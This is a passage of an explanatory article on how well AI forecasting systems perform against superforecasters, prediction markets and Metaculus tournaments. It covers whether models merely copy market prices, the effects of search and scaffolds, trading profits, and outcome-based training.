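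Metaculus also ranks general models that it runs with a simple prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) concluded from this ranking that by May such models were approaching the Community Prediction but were still far below the Pros. The Community Prediction is a weighted median of everyone's forecasts, and is the closest measure on the site to an average of human opinion. A team of the best specialised bots had probably passed it, since that team roughly tied with the Pros, who forecast better than the Community Prediction. This evidence is indirect because the Community Prediction was not included in the match.

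### Why ten bots did better than 274

Wilson also combined the forecasts of all 274 bots from summer 2026. That team scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the team of the ten best. Larger teams had also done worse in the spring tournament, where teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and the decline beyond that levelled off at around 50 bots.

This is consistent with the mathematics of crowds, which guarantees only that the mean forecast beats the crowd's average member. The average entrant was much weaker than the top ten. In the spring, Metaculus itself entered 65 bots that used the same basic prompt with different models, some more than a year old.

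Suppose an event has an 80% chance. Ten good bots forecast 78%, and the other 264 miss an important news story and forecast 60%. The median of all 274 is 60%, which in the long run scores about 9 points per question lower than a forecast of 80%, while the ten good bots score only about 0.1 lower. Adding a thousand more of the weaker bots would leave the median at 60%.

Extra bots add little even if they are as good as the first ten, because their errors overlap. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging leaves this fraction of the typical squared error:

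*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*.

If the bots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten bots still has 55% of a single bot's error, and the average of 274 has just over 50%. The other 264 bots can remove only about five percentage points, and they can easily add more error than that if they are worse forecasters.

The real bots are probably highly correlated. In a survey after the spring tournament, all ten of the best-placed outside bot makers who replied said they had used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. A few makers try to counteract this. The builder of the best open-source bot, which came 11th, included xAI's Grok because its errors correlated weakly with the other models' errors.

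Schoenegger and colleagues' twelve models also differed widely in quality. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the 0.20 of the whole group, which included a model that scored 0.38. With 31 questions, GPT-4's lead could be luck, but we would expect such a lead when weak forecasters are given as much weight as strong ones. Human crowds have the same weakness, which is one reason ten selected Pros can outperform a Community Prediction that includes everyone who takes part.

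### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete individually against anyone who wants to take part. It is the site's most popular tournament for people, and runs for a few months at a time with about $5,000 in prizes, which bots cannot win. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* recommends it to bot makers as a way to compare their bots with humans.

In the summer 2025 Cup, a forecasting tournament, a bot from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The best bot in the previous Cup had come 25th. When the summer contest opened, participants expected the top bot to score 40% of the top humans' average, but Mantic's scored more than 80%. *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026) reports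 that Mantic's bot then came fourth in the autumn Cup, which ended in January 2026.

A bot from another start-up, Preseen, came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In July, during the summer Cup, Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win it at 15%. By 20 August a bot called laertes led the provisional standings with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. In September The Economist covered the Cup in an article about AI beating some of the best human forecasters. Alexander cited that article in November, along with the ForecastBench results, as evidence that AI had caught up with the best forecasters. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

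### What fifty questions can show

Each Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so a single one can change the ranking. In late 2024, the best bot in Metaculus's bot tournament forecast whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. It put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when the true figure was $3.6 trillion, and gave a probability of 3%. The Pros, who knew the right value, gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot's error gained it 124 points on the Pros.

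The spring 2026 FutureEval results show roughly how much luck affects scores over a season. The 95% interval around an individual Pro's average score was about ±7 points on 99 questions, and would be about ±10 on 50. The best and worst of the ten Pros differed by less than 7 points, so a single Cup could easily rank them in a different order.

Few people or bots stay at the top from one Cup to the next. Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the people and two of the bots in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

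The best bot's rank can also improve just because more bots enter. If 20 equally good forecasters compete and one of them is a bot, its average rank will be 10.5. If five are bots, the best of the five will have an average rank of 3.5, although no bot has improved. The steady rise from eighth place to first therefore exaggerates the progress of any particular system, especially as different makers built the leading bot at different times. But luck is a much weaker explanation for bots taking half of the top ten places in August, unless they were already about as good as the leading humans.

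A bot can finish ahead of most entrants without beating most of the regular competitors, because the leaderboard ranks everyone by total points and many entrants answer only a few questions. *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* emphasizes that Mantic's bot outperformed 99% of the human competitors. But in one Cup covered by *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot run by Metaculus itself came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, ahead of 97% of the field. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the bottom half. Mantic's fourth place is impressive mainly because of the regular competitors it finished above.

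De Neufville points out that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the human side of the Cup is not purely human either. He compares the bots' success in recent Cups to exhibition results, which are weaker evidence than a strict head-to-head contest. But he also describes a bot doing work that few people would do for a share of $5,000. To answer one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board.

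All the questions in these contests are also short-term, as Good Judgment notes, because organisers need answers before they can announce a winner. A bot or person that forecasts well over three months might do much worse over ten years.

Another reason for caution about the Cup is that entrants can copy the Community Prediction, which Metaculus hides when a question opens but reveals later. This would work well because the Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A bot could therefore come eighth without being better than the average of human opinion. The FutureEval match is better evidence of independent skill because the bots never saw the Pros' forecasts.

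## Do the models forecast, or repeat the market price?

A high score on ForecastBench's market questions doesn't by itself show that a model can forecast. The benchmark supplies a recent market price or crowd forecast with each of these questions, and a model can score well by copying it. The superforecasters also saw one in 2024.

At least one model, GPT-4.5, got its score largely by repeating the market price. In October 2025 it was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts. Half of the forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price, and 26 of 122 matched it exactly. Those prices were about ten days old, so copying the newer prices available online would have been a better approach.

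People also rely on the market price. *The copier line* quotes a superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right", and mentions another who moved their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. This is sensible for anyone who wants a good forecast, but it means we have to compare both people and models with the price before crediting them with skill of their own.

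### What a copier would score

*The copier line*, written under the name Dominus, makes this comparison. It uses the benchmark's published forecasts and scoring code to calculate what someone would have scored in August 2026 by submitting the market price they saw.

ForecastBench compares each market forecast with the price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster exactly as accurate as that price would have scored 72.26 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The price in the prompt is ten days older. It was slightly less accurate on 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077 for the newer price (lower is better). Copying the older price would therefore have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index.

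| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench ran its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Without the price, the models scored barely above 50, which is the score for always answering 50%. Seeing the price raised the score in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. But submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by copying the market price.

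Dominus also tested 527 entries individually, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for lucky results among so many tests.

Probably fewer than 442 entries did worse than the price in their prompts. Dominus describes all 442 as worse than the price they were given, but the test compares them with the newer price from the due date. An entry that copied the price in its prompt exactly would do about 0.008 worse than the newer price on average, and with enough questions the test would count that as a loss.

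The finding that no entry beat the market is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the test could not have identified just one or two entries that were truly better. To estimate the role of luck, Dominus redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times, which can't produce a p-value below 0.0005. With 527 tests, the correction for multiple testing then accepts either no winners or at least six.

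Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus thinks it fair to leave these two results uncorrected, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start, than for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard, largely due to the same results.

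If Cassi's lead is real, it can't be explained by copying a newer price from the same site, because even the price on the due date would have scored more than four points lower. Cassi could have found a better price elsewhere. Some of the benchmark's questions come from Manifold, where people trade play money, and a busier exchange may have had a market on the same event. Otherwise, Cassi must have known or worked out something the traders had missed.

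The counts are Dominus's own, but other sources support the general pattern. The institute confirms that the prices were about ten days old and that several models copied them. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, reports that the best model in the original ForecastBench study scored 0.109 on market questions, where the price alone scored 0.096. Lower scores are better, so the model would have improved its score by repeating the price in its prompt.

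### Why resemblance is not enough

Several anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard give forecasts close to the market price. One of them, listed as "red-lizard", was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. This suggests copying, though some of the agreement could arise without it. About half of all market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, and two people forecasting independently will often both give an unlikely event a 1% chance.

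Outside teams don't publish their prompts either. A forecast that matches the market could come from a system that copied the supplied price, looked up a newer one, or reached the same figure independently. Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that the institute had announced parity without examining whether the leading systems were forecasting independently. The complaint is fair, but the published forecasts alone aren't enough to tell whether they were.

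Disagreeing with the price proves little too, since a model could take the price and add random errors to it. A stronger test is to mix the model's forecast into the price and see whether the result is more accurate than the price alone. If the model gets a weight of *w* and the price gets 1 − *w*, then

Brier score of the mixture = *w* × model's score + (1 − *w*) × price's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*,

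where *D* is the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the price. This is the same algebra that makes a crowd better than its average member. It follows that giving the model a small weight improves on the price whenever *D* is larger than the amount by which the model's Brier score is worse than the price's.

For example, suppose two events both happen. The market prices implied probabilities of 60% and 80%, for a Brier score of 0.10. A model's forecasts were 90% and 50%, for a worse score of 0.13. Averaging the two gives 75% and 65%, which scores 0.0925, better than either. The model was less accurate overall, but its forecast for the first event contained information that the market price lacked.

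A model that only copies the market price can't improve it, because *D* is zero. A model that adds random errors to a well-calibrated price can't improve it either, because on average those errors worsen the model's own score by exactly *D*. The mixture test therefore distinguishes new information from both copying and noise.

### Plain models add almost nothing

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applies a test of this kind to about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds, held between July 2024 and May 2026. It is by Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems. The forecasts came from the benchmark's own models, some with the price in the prompt and some without. For each set of forecasts, the researchers fitted one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the model's forecast, then measured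 how much adding the model's forecast improved the log score.

Adding an input to a formula always improves its fit to the data used to build it, even if the input is pure noise. Noise improves the log score by an average of 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28, which is about as many as each superforecaster answered. Vaticinus Research subtracted this spurious gain from everyone's results.

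The models' remaining improvement in log score was about 0.001 per question, which is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 70% to 70.1%. The individual forecasts of 23 superforecasters from 2024 improved the log score by 0.09, which is like going from 70% to 77%. On the 56 questions that the superforecasters had answered, the models of the time added nothing.

Newer models added no more information to the market price than older ones did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, for models without access to the price, forecasts on market questions were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn or work out more of what traders already know without finding anything they have missed.

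The comparison with people is unequal, however, because the superforecasters could read the news, including anything published after the price was recorded. Many of the models had no news, and a model whose knowledge ended months earlier will rarely know something that traders don't. The result is therefore good evidence about models without search, but much weaker evidence about systems that can search.

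The superforecasters' lead over the market price is also uncertain. Only one round has human forecasts, and the two analyses score the price differently on nearly the same questions. Vaticinus Research gives it a Brier score of 0.131 and Dominus gives it 0.100, so the superforecasters' median was ahead by either 0.044 or 0.017. The two analyses may have used prices from different dates, but a ten-day difference changed the score by only 0.008 on average.

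Vaticinus Research also looked at outside teams' systems, many of which search for information. These systems improved the log score by 0.004, more than the plain models did, but almost all of this gain disappears when the best round is excluded.

### A search system against busy markets

Bridgewater's test used markets that should be harder to beat. It covered 322 markets on politics, economics and technology from a popular exchange that closed in April or May 2025, and left out those with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded or less than a week of trading. Bridgewater asked for forecasts on each market as of five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. In its system, several AI agents search the news separately, and the system then combines their forecasts.

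The system did worse than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 compared with 0.111, but a mixture of the two beat the market alone, scoring 0.106. The best mixture gave the system about a third of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. From the mixture formula, these scores imply that the system and the market typically disagreed by about 20 percentage points. That is too much disagreement for the system to have been merely repeating the price, and the improved score shows that it was not just adding noise.

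On these questions, the market's measure of average human opinion was more accurate than the model, but the model still contained information that the average lacked. This is good evidence that a model can do more than return the average of human opinion.

The improvement of 0.005 is small, though, and the test has fewer independent outcomes than its 1,610 questions, because all five forecasts for a market share one outcome. The events had also already happened when the system forecast them, so leaked information could have helped it. Bridgewater estimates that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. When the researchers replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious ForecastBench questions with 50%, the system's score worsened by only 0.0007. But their check for leaks had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in a sample they inspected by hand.

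A smaller test on live markets in August 2025 ruled out leakage. The researchers kept prices out of the prompts and blocked the main prediction-market sites. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. With so few markets, the system's lead could easily be luck. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than forecasting 50% every time.

*AIA Forecaster* also reports the combined effect of search and access to the market price on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.096 on these questions. The table gives the language model's score in each condition.

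| | Price not in the prompt | Price in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model was given a good price and made a less accurate forecast, as ForecastBench's own models did in Dominus's analysis. With search, it beat the price even without seeing it, and did better still when it was shown the price. A model that only copied the price couldn't produce this pattern. The test used only 76 questions, all from the past, so the exact figures may not hold up. But the pattern helps explain why Vaticinus Research found so little evidence of forecasting in plain models, while Bridgewater found some in a system that reads the news.

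The system probably did better on ForecastBench than on the 1,610 questions partly because the markets were different. ForecastBench includes sites where little or no money is at stake. Bridgewater chose markets with more trading, where someone is more likely to have already corrected an obvious error.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are an even harder case, because large sums depend on them and traders in several markets try to predict them. In July 2026 the Financial Times published a comparison of how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted these decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the test went back to November 2024 and used controls to keep later information from the model. The AI did about as well as the market. Harford, who writes for the same newspaper, also concludes from the evidence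 that AI does not beat the market on interest rates but is no worse.

The AI seems to have matched the market partly by following it. Its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its main reference points were Polymarket and a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. A system that copied the market price would also have tied with the market, so the tie is weak evidence of how well the AI could forecast the Fed's decisions without those prices.

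The test could hardly have shown a large difference. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the period covers only about 14 decisions, and the outcome is often almost certain beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that prices on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, implied a 99% chance of no change before the January 2026 meeting. If the Fed then made no change, a perfect forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0001 better than Kalshi's. Fortune also described a study covering February 2023 to mid-2025 in which Kalshi's forecasts had a 40% smaller average error than consensus forecasts.

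Some people have nevertheless forecast better than the market. Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times, found that superforecasters had beaten it on Fed decisions in 2023, in 2024 and in 2025 up to the time he wrote, according to a passage quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. In another article, quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, he found them 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025. An AI that matches the market can therefore still be less accurate than a small group of selected forecasters, even where a lot of money is at stake.

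Good Judgment's favourite example is the September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut rates. The superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it moved closer to the market. Their Brier scores differ very little. The superforecasters score 0, a market at 92% scores 0.0064, and an AI at 88% scores 0.0144. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores 1, so one correct forecast is weak evidence that such confidence was justified.

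Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers has to follow the market even when it overreacts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders largely ruled out further rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. This is a reasonable criticism of the system in the newspaper's test, but it doesn't apply to AI forecasters in general, because developers can withhold market prices from a model, as Bridgewater did in its live test.

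### What trading profits show

Someone who makes money on a prediction market has bet against prices that were wrong, whether through skill or luck. By mid-2026, several companies said their AI systems were making money this way. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch told him that it was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rose or fell, and that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

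A particular trader is unlikely to turn $35 into $2 million by luck alone. If every bet is fair, the trader's expected wealth stays at $35, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most about 1 in 57,000. But if tens of thousands of people try, one of them may well succeed, and that person is far more likely than those who lost their $35 to start a company and talk to a well-known blogger. Preseen's third place in the spring Metaculus Cup makes pure luck less plausible, because tournaments also record the results of those who do badly.

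Even if the profit came from skill, we can't tell from it how much better than the market the forecasts were. If a trader buys 50-cent contracts on events with a 55% chance, staking a tenth of their money each time, they can expect their total to grow by about 0.5% per bet in the long run. Ignoring fees and limits on the size of bets, about 2,200 such bets in a row, or around ten a day for seven months, would turn $35 into $2 million. If the events had a 70% chance instead, and the trader staked 40% each time, about 130 bets would be enough.

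A bot could therefore make a fortune from many small advantages. In the first of these examples, the trader's Brier score would be better than the market's by only 0.0025, too little for ForecastBench or Bridgewater's test to detect. Alexander thinks the number of markets a bot can trade explains much of the profit. A skilled person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the right price, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week.

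A trader can also make money by being fast, without forecasting much. If an official announcement settles a question and a contract that will now pay $1 still sells for 60 cents for the next ten seconds, the first trader to read the announcement can make 40 cents on each contract. Slower readers would draw the same conclusion from the announcement, but too late to buy at that price.

Traders can also choose where to bet, whereas ForecastBench counts a system's errors on every question. A trader can ignore 95 markets out of 100 and bet only on the five where the price looks wrong. A system could therefore be less accurate than the market on average and still make money, if it could recognise its better opportunities. These are most likely to be in small markets that few people watch. The founder told Alexander that the AI could not repeat its success on a larger scale because there is only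 so much easy money on Kalshi and the AI had already taken it.

One result from Preseen is harder to explain by speed or choice of bets. Its bot came first in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance, ahead of all the human entrants. Forecasters in the tournament get points for accuracy and can't make money by trading faster. In July, Alexander guessed that the best bots were very slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and very slightly worse at forecasting everything else.

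The founder also said that other people with similar AI systems had begun to compete for the remaining profits. When they trade, their systems' forecasts become part of the price. The prices in Bridgewater's markets from spring 2025 could still be treated as a measure of human opinion, but a system that ties with a Kalshi price in late 2026 may be tying partly with other AI systems.

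## Where skill beyond the average comes from

A forecaster can improve by being less erratic, less biased or better informed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to separate these sources of skill and explain why some people in Tetlock's tournament forecast so much better than others. The same division is useful for AI systems because developers have different methods for improving each source of skill.

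### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues illustrate the model with forecasts of the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. A forecaster with no other information should say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.188 (lower is better). One who has seen the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, for an expected score of 0.125. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin comes up heads 60% of the time says 36% and has an expected score of 0.200. A noisy forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This person also says 0% half the time and 50% half the time. These forecasts average 25%, which is correct, but their variation is unrelated to the outcome, so the expected score is 0.25, the same as for always saying 50%.

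For real events, the model assumes that all the relevant evidence adds up to one number, *E*, and that the event happens if *E* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of the evidence, *R*. Then

- bias = mean of *R* − mean of *E*
- information = covariance of *R* and *E*
- noise = variance of *R* − covariance of *R* and *E*

Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together. *E* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. Nobody can observe *E* or *R*, so researchers estimate all three quantities from many forecasts and outcomes. Overconfidence counts as noise in this model, because random errors tend to push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%.

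A month before the outcome, untrained people working alone scored 0.32 for information and 1.02 for noise, while superforecasters scored 0.60 for information and 0.28 for noise. The untrained people also overestimated how often the status quo would change, while the superforecasters had hardly any bias. Lower noise explains about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias about a third, and better information the rest. Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline may matter more than creativity. The tournament's short course in probability was designed to correct biases, but it helped individuals almost entirely by reducing noise.

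The model's three parts add up to a 47% improvement, but the Brier score actually improved by 58%, from 0.19 to 0.08. Superforecasters could also read their teammates' forecasts, which makes anyone's forecasts less erratic.

### Asking the same question more than once

Language models are noisy too, since the same model can give a different forecast each time it answers the same question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, gives an example from 2025. President Trump had ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the "Gulf of America", and one system forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would show the new name before July. The five forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

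One run's forecast started at 50% and dropped to 5% after the first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after the run found Trump's order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label. Several searches later, the run found that WorldAtlas uses fixed images instead of Google's maps, and the final forecast was 28%. WorldAtlas did not show the new name in time.

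On ForecastBench questions, averaging five runs of Murphy's system raised its Brier Index (higher is better) by 1.2 points over a single run. Three runs gave all but 0.2 points of that gain. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and add information. Averaging can even dilute information. Only one of the five WorldAtlas runs detected the fixed images, and an average gives that run a fifth of the weight.

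Mixing different models helps if they make different mistakes. Mantic, the start-up whose bot did well in the Metaculus Cup, looked for the best mix of five forecasts on past tournament questions. Its report, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026), says the best mix had two forecasts from a model Mantic had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that combining just those two gained little. Mantic seems to have chosen the mix using the same questions it scored it on, so the mix would probably do worse on new ones.

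### What search adds

Murphy also measured each part's contribution to the system by removing one part at a time (ablation). The full system lets a model search for up to ten steps. After each step, the model records its current probability, the evidence for and against, and any open questions. Murphy tested the system on 400 past ForecastBench questions without showing it the market price. The table shows how each alteration changed the Brier Index. Figures in italics could easily be due to chance.

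| Alteration | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search and no data tools | −9.2 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| No search | −8.4 | *−0.7* | −4.6 |
| All searches at once instead of one after another | *+1.7* | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No written record of beliefs | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Weaker model (Gemini 3 Flash) | −3.8 | *−0.8* | −2.3 |
| Market price shown | +7.1 | *+0.2* | +3.7 |

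Removing search hurt the forecasts twice as much as switching to a weaker model. Nearly all the loss was on market questions, which often depend on recent news. Searching step by step, with each query building on the last, made no measurable difference on those questions, though it helped a lot on dataset questions. Showing the system the market price improved its market forecasts almost as much as search did, so human opinion was still valuable even to a system that could read the news.

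Tests on past questions can exaggerate the value of search, because search can turn up pages that leak the answer. Murphy's own audit found a leakage rate of about 1.5% even after filtering. But in Bridgewater's small live test, reported in *AIA Forecaster*, the answers did not exist yet, and removing search still made the forecasts much worse.

### Cassi's scaffold

Cassi's system led the AI entries on ForecastBench in July 2026. Bastani and colleagues had described how it worked that January:

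1. A model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. A commercial search service fetches recent pages, and the scaffold discards the irrelevant or outdated ones.
3. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the version described) make forecasts from the remaining material.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces a single forecast.
5. If the question comes from a prediction site and the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may change it.

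The last step, the check against human opinion, improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The system was 0.017 behind the superforecasters at the time, and without this step the gap would have been more than 50% larger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by July Cassi had improved how the system gathers and organises information and uses data sources, but the overall design was similar.

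In a review of results up to May 2026, Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improved a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate the lead equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. The estimate is probably too high, because the five best bots in any tournament are likely to have been lucky as well as good. In Metaculus's first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, and simple bots that used the newest models sometimes finished in the top five.

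### Diligence in place of judgment

In 2025 de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting. They didn't seem good at producing new insights, and they lacked the feel for how things tend to go that people get from experience. By August 2026 he had come to think this intuition matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed evidence.

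His example is Preseen's bot, and he has a stake in the question because he works with the forecasting company. The bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

The results on superforecasters support de Neufville's argument, since less noise explained more of their advantage than better information did. There is also some evidence from a Metaculus survey of 39 bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament. The prize-winning bots typically called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the others. Of the top 15 makers, 40% said they calculated base rates (how often similar events had happened) rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. These are only correlations, and makers who calculate base rates rigorously are probably careful in other ways too.

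Choosing the right base rate still takes judgment. Murphy gave a model without search the historical frequency for each type of dataset question, and its Brier Index on those questions fell from 59.8 to 51.9, barely above the 50 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The frequencies were accurate for the type of question but often a poor guide to the particular question. They made no difference to the full system, which could look up better figures. De Neufville also concedes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

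### Training on what happened

Averaging doesn't correct a model that always errs in the same direction, and search may not either. Training on outcomes can correct this bias directly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Three of its five authors, including Turtel, work for Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, and Tetlock is one of the other two.

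The researchers generate yes-or-no questions from news stories, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. They set a forecast date for each question and collect summaries of articles published by then. A separate program determines the outcome from later articles, which the model in training never sees. The model reads the question and summaries, then answers eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. The reward for each answer is −(*f* − *o*)², the negative of the Brier score. The training algorithm then makes the reasoning behind better-than-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind worse ones less likely.

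Suppose there are just two answers, 20% and 40%, and the event does not happen. The rewards are −0.04 and −0.16, which average −0.10. The first reward is 0.06 above the average and the second is 0.06 below, so training moves the model towards the first answer.

The reward does not depend on what people thought about the event. If commentators give a certain kind of event an 80% chance and it happens half the time, training on their text alone pushes a model toward forecasting 80%, while training on outcomes pushes it toward 50%.

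Outcomes are a noisy guide, though, because an event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't. Developers could instead train a model to match market prices. In a simulation, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that outcomes were less biased than market prices but varied much more. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the market price implies 75%. The market's squared error is 0.0025. The average of *N* outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/*N*, so outcomes are the better guide only with more than 84 comparable questions. If the market is wrong by ten points, about 21 are enough. Outcome training therefore needs thousands of questions, and it has the greatest advantage where human opinion is most mistaken.

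Metaculus tried to match human opinion by changing the prompt instead of training the model. It optimised GPT-4.1's prompt to bring its forecasts close to the Community Prediction. The new prompt brought them closer than the old one did, but it did worse in live forecasting in autumn 2025, scoring 2.76 points per question compared with the old prompt's 4.71. One possible reason is that some Community Predictions may have been out of date.

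### How much outcome training has achieved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the trained model was far behind human traders.

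Outcome training can also make a model overconfident. The standard algorithm rescales the rewards on each question to a common size, which obscures how bad a rare, confident mistake is. With that algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, including a probability of exactly zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the rescaling, 8% of forecasts were that extreme.

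*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used questions that ask for an answer in words instead of yes or no. Its model has 8 billion parameters and learned from more than 50,000 questions (by Murphy's count) generated from the news. It forecast about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times larger. Its better calibration carried over to other kinds of task, and according to the paper's abstract, it made fewer false statements on a test of factual knowledge. One weakness of questions generated from the news is that newspapers report some events late, which makes those events easier to "predict".

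Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasting scores 100. The result is Mantic's own, and its publisher, Thinking Machines, sells the training service Mantic used. The test questions came from spring 2025, but the training questions ran to December 2025, so the model could have learned about the test period during training.

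Mantic also trained a version without its news research and forecasting tools. This version gained 3 points instead of 7, and never matched the *untrained* model that had the research and tools. In this experiment, good information and tools helped more than outcome training.

Lightning Rod (2026) reported that its Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench's live questions in July. The model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, had a Brier Index of 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. The announcement gives no score for the model before its forecasting training, so the ranking doesn't show how much that training contributed.

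### Better judgment or better calibration?

A model can improve its Brier score without getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if events it gives a 40% chance happen 30% of the time, it can improve its score by lowering those forecasts. To measure how much of the gain from training comes from such corrections, Turtel and colleagues applied the bias, information and noise model to GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts before and after training it on 7,076 questions. They tried several rewards, including one based on the Brier score and one based on the log score. The table shows how much changes in bias, information and noise each reduced the starting Brier score, alongside the superforecasters' results.

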